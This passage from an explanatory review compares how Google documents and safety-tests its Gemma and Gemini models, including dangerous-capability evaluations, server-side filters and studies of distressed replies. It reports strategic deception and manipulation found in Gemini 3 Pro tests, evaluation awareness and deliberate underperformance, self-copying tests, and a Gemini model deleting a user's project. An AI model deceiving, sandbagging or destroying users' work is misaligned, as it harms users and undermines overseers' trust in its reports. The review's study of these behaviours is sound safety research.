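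The documentation for Gemini 4 Argon is much longer, but most of it covers subjects other than training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on training and about thirty on loss of control, the risk that people become unable to correct or stop an AI system. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Google judged Argon's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of past models, though still "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". They audited Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that none published all five indicators they recommend for tracking how well a model's reasoning can be monitored.

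### Gemini without reinforcement learning

In a short post on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had skipped reinforcement learning. The team took the models as they were after pre-training, put them through SFT on Gemini's own mixture of examples, and stopped there. It then compared them with the released models on four kinds of test:

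- dilemmas in which an automated judge decided whether the model chose wrongly, and whether it realised that it was in a test
- harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful
- a programming task in which the model could cheat instead of making its code faster
- 50,000 anonymised prompts from free users of Google's AI Studio

The SFT-only models scored much like the released ones throughout, which the team had not expected. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pre-training and SFT together, and it plans to focus future safety work on SFT. It does not extend the conclusion to other model families and warns that later Gemini models may differ.

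If Gemini flatters its users, the example responses are therefore a more likely cause than the reward model. A Gemma model trained on the same examples could closely resemble Gemini, even if Google had trained it against a different reward model.

Two models can have the same refusal rate but refuse different requests. The team suspects that many of the problems its judges flagged in the user prompts were false alarms, and false alarms common to both models would make their scores look more alike.

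More importantly, SFT examples can carry the effects of earlier reinforcement learning. In the written answers to Stanford researchers that make up Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google disclosed that it used Gemini 1.5 and 2.X models to make synthetic data for Gemini 2.5. If those were the released versions, they had already been through reinforcement learning. If Google made some of Gemini 3's examples in the same way, a new model trained on them would pick up behaviors that its predecessors learned through reinforcement learning, even if Google skipped that stage for the new model.

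### Half a page on Gemma 4's post-training

Google published a technical report for Gemma 4, but its account of post-training is shorter than Gemma 3's. The Gemma Team describes the approach as "similar" to Gemma 3's, with an added thinking mode. A paragraph on filtering follows, almost unchanged from the Gemma 3 report. The rest of the section explains how to format a conversation.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not mention a teacher, a reward model, a reinforcement learning algorithm or weight averaging. Its reference list contains none of the papers on BOND, WARM, WARP or on-policy distillation. The report is more detailed on other subjects, giving the number of chips used to pre-train each model and a line-by-line procedure for resizing images.

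On the most generous reading, "similar" means that the whole Gemma 3 recipe still applies. This is plausible because many of the people who developed those methods are core contributors to Gemma 4. But the team could have replaced BOND with another algorithm, or stopped merging models, and still called the approach similar.

The team removed examples in which the model misstates its own identity, the same filter used for the first Gemma. Such examples are likely to appear when another assistant has written some of the data, but because the filter dates back to the first Gemma, it is not new evidence about Gemma 4's teacher.

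The Gemma 3 report's safety policies prohibited harmful disclosure of personal data and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The Gemma 4 list has neither rule, though the Gemini 3 Pro card still includes the medical one. Google may have only shortened the list for Gemma. If it also dropped the medical rule from Gemma's training, the two families would differ by design on questions such as whether to recommend an unproven cancer treatment.

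The table grades the last two generations of each family on the four levels of disclosure.

| Part of the recipe | Gemini 2.5 report | Gemini 3 Pro card | Gemma 3 report | Gemma 4 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of rewards | Method named | Method named | Method named | Absent |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | Step mentioned | Step mentioned | Method named | Absent |
| Averaging of policy models | Absent | Absent | Method named | Absent |
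| Training for thinking | Method named | Step mentioned | No thinking mode | Step mentioned |

The Gemini 3 Pro card is rated "method named" for rewards only because the Gemini 2.5 report had already explained the name. Gemma's documentation has declined more. In March 2025, Google documented algorithms and averaging better for Gemma than for Gemini, but by July 2026 it had published less about them for Gemma 4 than for any earlier numbered generation of Gemma.

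### Large gains without an explanation

The recipe may be "similar", but the results differ, as the table shows for the largest Gemma 3 model and the largest and smallest Gemma 4 models. Codeforces is a competitive programming site, and τ²-bench retail tests whether a model can handle a shop's customer service using software tools.

| Test | Gemma 3, 27 billion | Gemma 4, 2.3 billion | Gemma 4, 31 billion |
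|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 37.5 | 89.2 |
| Codeforces (Elo rating) | 110 | 633 | 2150 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1 | 44.0 | 80.0 |
| τ²-bench retail | 6.6 | 34.6 | 86.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 | 43.4 | 84.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad multiple-choice exam) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens, without thinking | 66.0 | 70.4 | 96.4 |

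Several changes could have produced these gains:

- Gemma 4 writes out its reasoning on all of these tests except RULER. Gemma 3 can't.
- A teacher may have supplied examples of that reasoning for Gemma 4 to imitate.
- Google may have run reinforcement learning for longer, or on more problems with checkable answers.
- Pre-training may have improved, through better data, more of it or a better teacher.

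Memorisation during pre-training probably doesn't explain the AIME score, because the problems date from 2026 and the pre-training data stops in January 2025. The team switched thinking off for RULER, so the improvement on that test must have another cause, possibly changes to the architecture.

The smallest Gemma 4 model beats the much larger Gemma 3 in mathematics and programming, roughly matches it in science, and loses on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge. One would expect these scores if learning to reason mattered more than learning facts, but they don't show how the model learned to reason.

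There are two main ways to teach it. In the first, a teacher T writes a line of reasoning and an answer, *z*, for each prompt *x*, and the student S trains to reproduce every token:

$$L_{\text{trace}} = -\sum_{t}\log p_S(z_t\mid x, z_{<t}),\qquad z\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x)$$

In the second method, the student writes its own reasoning and gets a verifiable reward if the final answer is correct, even if the steps are odd. The first method instead teaches the student how its teacher reasons. Both can raise a mathematics score, and developers often use one after the other.

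Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol is dangerous. A Gemini teacher's reasoning might weigh the chance that the user is a worried parent against the chance that the user is suicidal. If Gemma were trained on such reasoning, it would probably learn to weigh the same things, and its reasoning would be a fairly good guide to Gemini's. It would be a poor guide if Gemma learned to reason from mathematics problems alone, because its approach to the paracetamol question would have to come from somewhere else.

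The Gemma Team could have narrowed the possibilities by publishing scores for the pre-trained models, as it did for Gemma 3, or scores on the same text tests with and without thinking. Outsiders can run both comparisons, because Google released the pre-trained weights and users can turn thinking on with a marker in the system instructions. Neither comparison would distinguish the effects of a teacher's reasoning from those of longer reinforcement learning, since both happen between the pre-trained and final weights.

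Gemma 4 improved much more on tests than in human preference ratings. Its mathematics score was four times Gemma 3's, but on the Arena leaderboard of June 2026, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was rated 1451 and Gemma 3 was rated 1366. That 85-point lead corresponds to winning about 62% of direct comparisons, and it is smaller than the 118-point lead Gemma 3 had over Gemma 2 on the leaderboard of March 2025.

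### Gemini 3 as a source of Gemma 4's data

The clearest statement that a Gemini model was used to train Gemma 4 comes from the summary of training content that European Union law requires, not from the technical report. In the summary, Google says it "relied on the externally available Gemini 3 family of models" to generate synthetic data, and that it may also use fine-tuned versions of internal models. For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google never named the larger model that supplied the responses.

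The answer has two weaknesses as evidence. Google doesn't specify whether the synthetic data was used in pre-training, post-training or both. Google also gave the identical answer in its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family, which would mean that those models were trained partly on text generated by their own family. That is possible, since the family includes later models built on Gemini 3 Pro, but Google may instead have copied the answer from one form to the other.

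The dates offer some support for the view that Google used Gemini 3 in post-training rather than pre-training. Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, less than five months before Gemma 4, and post-training is the last stage of training. But Google had Gemini 3 internally before its release and could have used it to rewrite older documents for pre-training.

If Gemini 3 did write Gemma 4's example responses, the interpretability team's result becomes much more relevant to Gemma, because example responses appear to shape most of Gemini's safety behaviour and Gemma 4 would have learned from a model trained on such examples. Gemma 4 would be imitating Gemini's finished behaviour rather than its training examples, but this would still connect the two more closely than a shared formula or a shared list of prohibited content.

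### Later documents, and some missing ones

Google published the Gemma 4 report about three months after the weights and the model card. For each of the first three generations, it had published the report in the same month as the first weights.

Gemma 3n, a 2025 model for phones and other small devices, seems never to have had a technical report. Google DeepMind's index of model cards has an entry for it from June 2025. The Gemma 4 report cites a technical report for each of the first three Gemma generations but only a web page for Gemma 3n.

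The European summaries were also late. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), Open Future complained that Google had launched Gemini 3 in the EU with only a brief description of its training data, although the law's requirements had applied since August. Google's summary for Gemini 3 is dated 2 July 2026, more than seven months after the launch. The one for Gemma 4 is dated 31 July, two days before the EU began enforcing the rule.

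### How outsiders score Google's transparency

The best-known measure of transparency is a yearly index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of the finished model. Google submitted its own answers, which the researchers assessed. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Google's score dropped 6 points, placing it in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. The researchers had replaced many indicators since 2024, so part of the drop may come from harder questions.

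Google's answers on Gemini 2.5 earned it 8 points on the 34 indicators about how a company builds its model. It earned none for the size of the model's data, the languages in it, the instructions to the people who create data, or the computing power used.

The Stanford researchers gave Google full marks for disclosing the stages of training, based on a three-item list of data filtering with conditional pre-training, SFT, and RLHF. That list would count only as "step mentioned" on the four levels of disclosure. A developer could therefore score well on these indicators without naming any method.

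Other measures cover different kinds of openness:

| Measure | What it scores | Google's result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | 100 indicators for each company | Middle group, which averaged 36 | 41 |
| *MÖVE*, June 2026 | 21 documentation questions for each model | Gemma 3 27B: 31 out of 42 | 26.9 |
| *Silent Updates*, August 2026 | Disclosure of changes after release | 48.6%, fourth of nine | 44.4% |
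| AIAL, August 2026 | EU training summary for Gemma 4 | 59.5% for transparency | – |

*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector use, ranks Gemma 3 and two Gemma 2 models third of 39, tied with five models from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. *Silent Updates* (2026) covers whether companies tell users when they change a deployed model. This matters for comparing Gemini with Gemma because results from testing Gemini in March may no longer hold in June, while downloaded Gemma weights stay the same.

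The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) uses the scoring method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), which grades each part of a summary for qualities such as clarity and completeness. Scores vary widely within a document. For Gemma 4, AIAL gave the section on synthetic and other data 78% for transparency and the section on public datasets 7%.

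The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* also has 46 entries for summaries that should exist but that the lab can't find. Fourteen of them are for Google models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. The lab calls the list preliminary, and it may count too many summaries as missing. For example, it includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google says is covered by its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

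### Google's reasons for withholding details

Google gave the Stanford researchers two main reasons, security and competition. It said detailed information about training data could help attackers poison the data or extract private information. It also argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", and it called the cost of building Gemini highly confidential.

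The security argument is reasonable for lists of data sources, because an attacker who knew that Google trained on a particular public website could plant text there. The argument is much weaker for methods. Knowing that a model was trained with BOND gives an attacker very little, and Google named BOND, WARM and WARP in the Gemma 3 report.

Competition is a more convincing reason to keep methods private, and Gemma now has strong competitors. On the June 2026 leaderboard, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 was only 24 points behind the highest-rated open model, GLM 5.1, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. A recipe that gets this result from a small model would be valuable to rivals. But Google gave these reasons for Gemini 2.5, and the Gemma Team gives none for saying less about Gemma 4.

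## Safety tests and safeguards outside the model (2024 to 2026)

Google has published more about what its models must not produce, and how it checks them, than about how it trains them. Having to follow the same rules and pass the same tests would be some reason to expect Gemma and Gemini to behave similarly, even without knowing how they were trained. The written rules are nearly the same, but the published tests differ a lot, and Gemini has protections that a Gemma download doesn't include.

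### The written rules, line by line

The table compares the safety policies that the Gemini Team listed for Gemini 2.5 with those in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*.

| Prohibited content | Gemini 2.5 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and exploitation | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Hate speech | Listed | Listed, together with harassment | Listed |
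| Harassment | Listed | Listed, together with hate speech | Listed |
| Dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or self-harm | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Sexually explicit content | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Medical advice against the consensus | Listed | Listed | Missing |
| Harmful disclosure of personal information | Mentioned below the list | Listed | Missing |

The difference over personal information is smaller than it looks. Just below its list, the Gemini Team gives the disclosure of harmful personal data as an example of what the policies should prevent. For Gemma 4, the Gemma Team mentions personal information only as something it filtered out of the training data.

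The Gemma and Gemini teams also ran almost the same privacy test in 2025. They gave a model 50 tokens from a training document and checked whether it produced the next 50. They then used the same Google tool to search the memorised text for personal information, and found none for Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 or Gemini 2.5. The test covers only memorised text, so it doesn't show whether these models would help someone piece together a stranger's address from web pages.

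It is less clear why Gemma 4's list has no medical rule. Gemma 3's list is the same as Gemma 2's, but Gemma 4's examples closely follow Gemini 2.5's, such as "dehumanizing members of protected groups" for hate speech. The Gemma Team seems to have replaced its old list with newer company wording and dropped the medical rule in the process, perhaps on purpose.

A list like this is weak evidence about training, because either can change without the other. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 had identical lists, although the team changed the rewards and much else between them.

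The missing line matters for the test results because the Gemma Team reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models "in every category of content safety". If medical advice is no longer a category, that statement could be true even if Gemma 4 handles medical advice worse than its predecessors. Researchers could ask Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 the same questions, such as whether a diabetic can replace insulin with a herbal remedy. Worse answers from Gemma 4 would suggest that Google had dropped the rule from training. Better answers would be only weak evidence that Google had kept it, because a more capable model also knows more medicine.

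### How Google tests Gemini

Besides the automated checks that developers use during training, Google described three kinds of test for Gemini 2.5.

| Test | Who runs it | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance evaluations | A Google group outside the development team | Broken safety policies, unfair bias, risks to children |
| External safety testing | Independent groups, which Google pays | Dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, by methods the groups choose |
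| Frontier Safety Framework tests | Google DeepMind | Abilities that could lead to severe harm |

The developers never see the assurance group's prompts and receive only general findings from it. The group's results also go to an internal council that advises on release. For Gemini 2.5, the group found more violations in answers about images than in answers to other kinds of input. It also found that the models were more likely to make unsupported guesses about people in photographs who had lighter skin. The group updates its prompts so often that strict comparisons between model generations are difficult.

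The outside groups had access to an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for several weeks. They could turn off its safety filters but couldn't examine its weights. One group found that the model's ability to scheme was similar to that of other models. Another found that its answers on chemistry and biology were often accurate but too general to help a malicious person. Nobody outside Google tested the final version under this programme. The Flash models had no outside testing, because Google reserves such testing for the most capable models with the largest gains.

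The Frontier Safety Framework tests are used to assess whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level, to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, but it reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks.

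Later Pro models have stayed between the alert threshold and the critical level. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, each at the level of an experienced professional, compared with 6 for Gemini 2.5 models. A challenge counted as solved if one of many attempts succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11. It completed none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack, and Google concluded that it was still below the critical level. In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level.

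Google has also changed how it measures these levels. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The later Gemini 3 Pro did not, but by then Google had revised the framework to focus on expected harm in the real world, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the new standard.

Some of the Gemini 3 Pro tests measured the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. It used manipulative techniques more often than 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a user reach a decision. A study with 610 people found no significant difference in how well the two models changed beliefs or behaviour. Outside testers also found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was too poor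 at avoiding detection and understanding its own situation.

This kind of testing becomes less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested. Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of weapons risks.

### How Google tests Gemma

Google's most detailed safety results for Gemma date from 2024. The Gemma Team ran the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 through many of the dangerous-capability tests that Google had used on Gemini.

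| Test | Gemma 2, 27 billion | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Easier hacking challenges solved | 34 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking challenges solved | 1 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Harder hacking challenges solved | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Steps completed towards running copies of itself on other machines | 22 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Accuracy on SecretPatch, a test of detecting vulnerable code | 72% | 67% |
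| People who felt a personal connection after a chat | 80% | 82% |
| People who would speak to it again | 75% | 70% |
| People it persuaded to click a suspicious link | 34% | 36% |
| People it persuaded to run unreadable code | 11% | 17% |

Gemma 2 was well behind Gemini 1.5 Pro in hacking but close to it in building rapport. The rapport study had only 100 participants, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. In the self-copying tests, neither model finished any of the ten full tasks, and Gemma 2 failed even the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet.

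The team also had people compare Gemma's answers to safety prompts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 won 53% of comparisons and lost 38%. The older Gemma 1.1, with 7 billion parameters, won 37% and lost 52%.

For Gemma 3, the team chose what it calls a "streamlined" set of tests. People checked the model's answers to a large number of machine-written hostile prompts, and the team describes the rate of violations only as low. The model also answered multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and the team reports that its knowledge was low without giving a score. The team reports no tests of hacking, self-copying or persuasion, although Gemma 3 was much better at programming than Gemma 2.

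Google DeepMind explains in its Gemini 3 Pro report that the knowledge tested by multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient to cause harm. A model that fails them is therefore unlikely to be much help with a weapon, but one that passes needs further tests. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google also used open-ended questions and had experts try to get useful help from the model for each stage of an attack. Without Gemma 3's scores, outsiders can't judge how close it was to needing these further tests.

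The Gemma Team makes a stronger claim for Gemma 4, that it "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". The team ran the tests without safety filters and reports "minimal policy violations" for text and image prompts at every size, along with few unjustified refusals. It gives no scores, and no safety result for audio, which three of the five models accept. Google's assurance tests of Gemini 2.5, by contrast, covered audio and video.

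"The same" is also ambiguous because Google tests some Gemini models more than others. It could mean the full set of tests for a new Pro model or the smaller set for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no outside testers. A few lines later, the team describes balancing "development speed with targeted safety testing", a phrase it had used to justify running fewer tests on Gemma 3.

### The argument from a more capable model

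The Gemma Team's main reason for testing Gemma 3 less was a rule of thumb that thorough tests of a more capable model "often" give enough assurance about less capable ones. Let *c* be a model's ability in one dangerous field, such as hacking, and *T* the critical level for that field. If Gemma is no more able than Gemini, and Gemini is below the critical level, Gemma must be below it too:

$$c_{\text{Gemma}} \le c_{\text{Gemini}} < T$$

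Google reasons similarly when it leaves the Gemini Flash models out of external testing. The argument also works fairly well for Gemma 4 and cyberattacks. About six weeks before releasing Gemma 4, Google had found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below the critical level, and a model with 31 billion parameters was unlikely to be better at cyberattacks than Google's most advanced one.

The first inequality has to hold in every dangerous field, though, and general ability is only a rough guide to ability in each one. Gemma 2, for example, solved about half as many easy hacking challenges as Gemini 1.5 Pro but was not much worse at winning people's trust. Once Gemini reaches a critical level, the second inequality fails. Gemini's results then no longer show whether Gemma is below that level, and Google would have to test Gemma directly.

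Open weights weaken the argument further, because people will also use modified versions of the model that Google tested. Someone could train Gemma on specialised data to raise its ability in one field, or train away its refusals. Better tools could also make the same weights more useful years later. The Gemma Team acknowledges that a release is irreversible and that this "requires rigorous risk assessment", but explains in the same paragraph why it chose the streamlined tests.

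After Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert threshold, Google planned to test more often and speed up its safeguards. It could also retest Gemma, but it couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary of the framework's current version, notes that Google recommends a level of security for each critical capability level. This security protects the weights from theft, so it has no use for a model that anyone can download. Google pairs it with deployment safeguards, which also depend on Google's control of the model.

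The greater problem for alignment is that the argument covers only what a model can do. Google post-trained Gemma and Gemini separately, and a weaker model can easily be more prone to harmful behavior. If Gemini answered 2% of requests for help with stalking someone and Gemma answered 30%, Gemma could be more dangerous to the person being stalked even if it were worse than Gemini at every task in the framework. In a real example, Gemini 3 Pro attempted manipulation more often than 2.5 Pro but was not measurably better at it.

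The Gemma Team made a second argument for both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. It expected each release to have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models already existed. The leaderboard in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* offers some support for extending this argument to Gemma 4, since seven larger open models rank above it. But the smallest of those has 744 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. A compressed version of the largest Gemma 4 needs about 19 gigabytes of memory for its weights and fits on a high-end graphics card, so it could give new abilities to people who can't run the larger models. Even where this argument holds, it concerns only how much harm a release adds and gives no reason to think that Gemma behaves like Gemini.

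### Protections that Google keeps on its servers

Requests to Gemini go through Google's servers, so Google can use safeguards that are not part of the model's weights. It can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, usually with a classifier, a separate model that labels text or images as acceptable or not. Google can also look for patterns across many requests and close the accounts of people who break its rules.

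| Protection | Gemini | Downloaded Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | In the weights | In the weights, but users can train them away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Google can run them | Each developer has to add them |
| Monitoring of use | Google can see requests | Google can't see requests |
| Action against abuse | Google can close an account | There is no account to close |
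| Repairs after release | Google can change the model or the filters | Users can keep the old version |

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a model that operates software on a user's behalf. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, Google trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions and also uses external monitoring and filtering while it works.

When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, it gave vetted cybersecurity defenders access without the usual guardrails through its Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. If the defenders used the same weights as everyone else, the guardrails were outside the model, but Google may instead have trained a more permissive version for them. In either case, "Gemini 4 Argon" can refer to systems that respond very differently to the same request.

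Google uses Gemini, or custom versions of it, in Search, the research assistant NotebookLM and the coding agent Jules. The assurance group passes its findings to the teams that deploy models, and those teams can add filters suited to each product. A refusal in one product may therefore come from a filter that another product doesn't have.

### What Gemma developers get instead

Google offers Gemma developers tools for building similar protections. ShieldGemma 2, a 4-billion-parameter classifier built on Gemma 3, labels images for dangerous content, sexually explicit content and violence. A picture-sharing service could run every upload through it and block the images it flags. Google DeepMind also lists a model card for the first ShieldGemma, which classifies text.

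These three labels don't cover all of Google's safety policies. ShieldGemma 2 has no label for bad medical advice or for a photograph that reveals someone's address, so a developer would need another safeguard to block those. Google's Responsible Generative AI Toolkit includes a method for building custom classifiers from a few examples, as well as tools for comparing two models' answers and finding faults in prompts.

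All of this is optional. A hospital might add filters, keep records and have staff review doubtful answers, while a hobbyist might run the model without them. Google also released Gemma 4 under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the model for. The Gemma Team wrote in the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 reports that it had received no reports of malicious use. This is weak evidence of safe use, because Google can't see what people do with their own copies and someone who misuses Gemma is unlikely to report it.

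### How filters can mislead a comparison

Suppose researchers send 1,000 dangerous requests to Gemini through Google's service and the same 1,000 to a downloaded Gemma. Suppose also that Google's filter catches 80% of the harmful answers Gemini writes. The numbers below are invented.

| Training | Harmful answers Gemini writes | Harmful answers that reach Gemini's users | Harmful answers that reach Gemma's users |
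|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Different | 50 | 10 | 10 |

In the first row, Gemma looks five times as dangerous as Gemini, although both models learned the same behaviour. In the second row, they look equally safe, although Gemma learned to avoid harmful answers much better. Filters can also make Gemini look too cautious. If both models wrongly refuse 20 of 1,000 harmless requests, and Gemini's filter wrongly blocks another 10 answers, Gemini's users will see 30 failures and Gemma's will see 20.

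A real filter would be harder to correct for than the one in this example. It may catch nearly all obvious requests for weapons but miss the disguised ones that also get past the model, so researchers can't multiply Gemini's rate by five to get the model's rate without the filter.

The fairest way to compare the two families would be to turn off the filters for both, as the Gemma Team did when it tested Gemma 4. Google lets developers lower or switch off some of Gemini's filters in AI Studio, which removes part of the difference. Researchers outside Google still can't confirm that no other check affects Gemini's answers, but they can rule this out for Gemma by running the weights on their own computers.

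## Whether Gemma behaves like Gemini: tests of the released models (2025 to 2026)

Outside researchers can ask Gemma and Gemini the same questions and compare the answers. Chatbots from different companies already behave alike in many ways, so similarities between Gemma and Gemini are evidence of shared training only if the two resemble each other more than they resemble other companies' models. At least one trait of the 2025 models met that standard. When users repeatedly told them they were wrong, both families wrote replies that sounded distressed, which other companies' models hardly ever did.

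### Distress after repeated rejection

By August 2025 the press had reported that Gemini had called itself a failure and, in one such episode, deleted a user's project. Google said it was working on a fix. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested how common the behaviour was in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave nine models a task and rejected each answer, over conversations of three to eight turns. Most tasks were number puzzles with no solution, and the rest were factual questions, opinion questions and real users' prompts.

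The researchers collected 4,000 replies from each model. A Claude model rated the most negative passage in each reply from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (extreme distress), and a rating of 5 or more counted as high frustration. Claude's developer, Anthropic, competes with Google and supported the study. As an independent check, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini re-rated 260 of the replies, and its ratings were within one point of Claude's 78% of the time.

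| Model | Developer | Highly frustrated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Google | 35.0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | Google | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.8% |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Alibaba | 0.2% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion | Allen Institute for AI | Under 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Under 0.1% |

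The four Google models showed high frustration most often, but their rates differed widely. The larger Gemma showed it nearly three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13 times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rate was closer to Claude's than to Gemma's. Gemma's responses sometimes broke down into capital letters, emoji and nonsense, while Gemini stayed coherent but called its own work "unacceptable" or "inexcusable".

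Gemma and Gemini used similar words when frustrated. For several models, the researchers list the 20 words that best separate the most frustrated replies to number puzzles from the calmest. The lists for the larger Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash share eight words, including "struggling", "failures", "myself" and "breath". Gemma's list shares no words with the lists for Claude, Grok and OLMo. This is partly because those models' most frustrated replies were barely frustrated and were full of words like "denominator".

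The test may also exaggerate the difference between Gemma and Gemini. When the researchers hid Gemma's own earlier replies from it, about 14% of its replies to the puzzles were highly frustrated by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% in the normal version. Frustrated replies lead to more frustrated replies, so a small difference between the models at the start can become a large one by the eighth reply. Google may also have changed Gemini in response to the press reports, but it can't update downloaded copies of Gemma 3. The researchers switched reasoning off, but they warn that Gemini 2.5 Pro may still have done some hidden reasoning.

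### Where the habit came from

Soligo and colleagues then compared the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 3. Pre-trained models don't reliably hold a conversation, so the researchers gave every model the same half-written replies to continue. They took 20 Gemma replies that expressed high frustration, cut them short, and had Claude paraphrase them so that Gemma wouldn't gain an advantage from its own style. Some openings stopped at the first emotional phrase, while others, used only for the puzzles, stopped after 20 tokens, before the text turned emotional.

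The pre-trained models behaved similarly. On ordinary questions, 14% of OLMo's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's. Post-training made the models differ more. With the 20-token openings, the share of Gemma's continuations that were highly frustrated rose from 2% before post-training to 6% afterwards, while the share for the instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo was 0%.

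Shared pre-training data is therefore an unlikely explanation for the likeness between Gemma and Gemini, at least by itself. Size doesn't explain it either, since the Qwen and OLMo models in the main test are slightly larger than the larger Gemma and stayed calm. Two better explanations remain:

- **A common teacher.** Gemma 3's unnamed teacher may have been a Gemini model that wrote such replies. Neither Gemini 2.5 model had the habit as strongly as Gemma, but Google ties Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.0, which the study didn't include.
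- **Similar preferences.** Google may have trained both families on comparisons in which raters preferred a grovelling apology to a model that stood its ground.

The researchers reply in the comments on *gemma needs help*, their post about the study, that the cause is hard to establish without details of the training. One commenter connects the distress with flattery, suggesting that a model trained very hard to please has nothing left to offer when the user refuses to be pleased. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI (2026), attributes such differences in personality to each developer's "idiosyncratic mixes of data and post-training techniques", which is compatible with both explanations.

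After SFT on 650 calm replies failed, the researchers easily removed the habit with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. One pass through 280 pairs, all from number puzzles, cut Gemma's rate from 35% to 0.3% across every kind of task without lowering its scores in mathematics and reasoning.

If 280 comparisons can remove a trait, two models can differ on that trait even when they share nearly all of their post-training. Google could have suppressed most of the distress in Gemini 2.5 Pro by adding too little data for any technical report to mention.

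### Gemma 4 mostly lost it

Dhoot and Shah, in *failing to ragebait the new gemma*, repeated the rejection test on Gemma 4. Its replies still grew more frustrated from turn to turn and were slightly more frustrated than those of other companies' models, but far less so than Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 deleted itself in roughly 30% to 50% of cases, and Gemma 4 never did. When the researchers rewrote Gemma 4's first six replies to sound frustrated, its next replies became calmer, whereas Gemma 3 continued in the same tone. They found no clear reason for the change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.

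As Gemma 4's visible replies became more frustrated, its written reasoning stayed analytical, whereas in Claude Sonnet 4.6 frustration rose in both. The error bars were wide, but the result raises the possibility that Google trained Gemma 4 to stop expressing frustration without changing whatever produced it.

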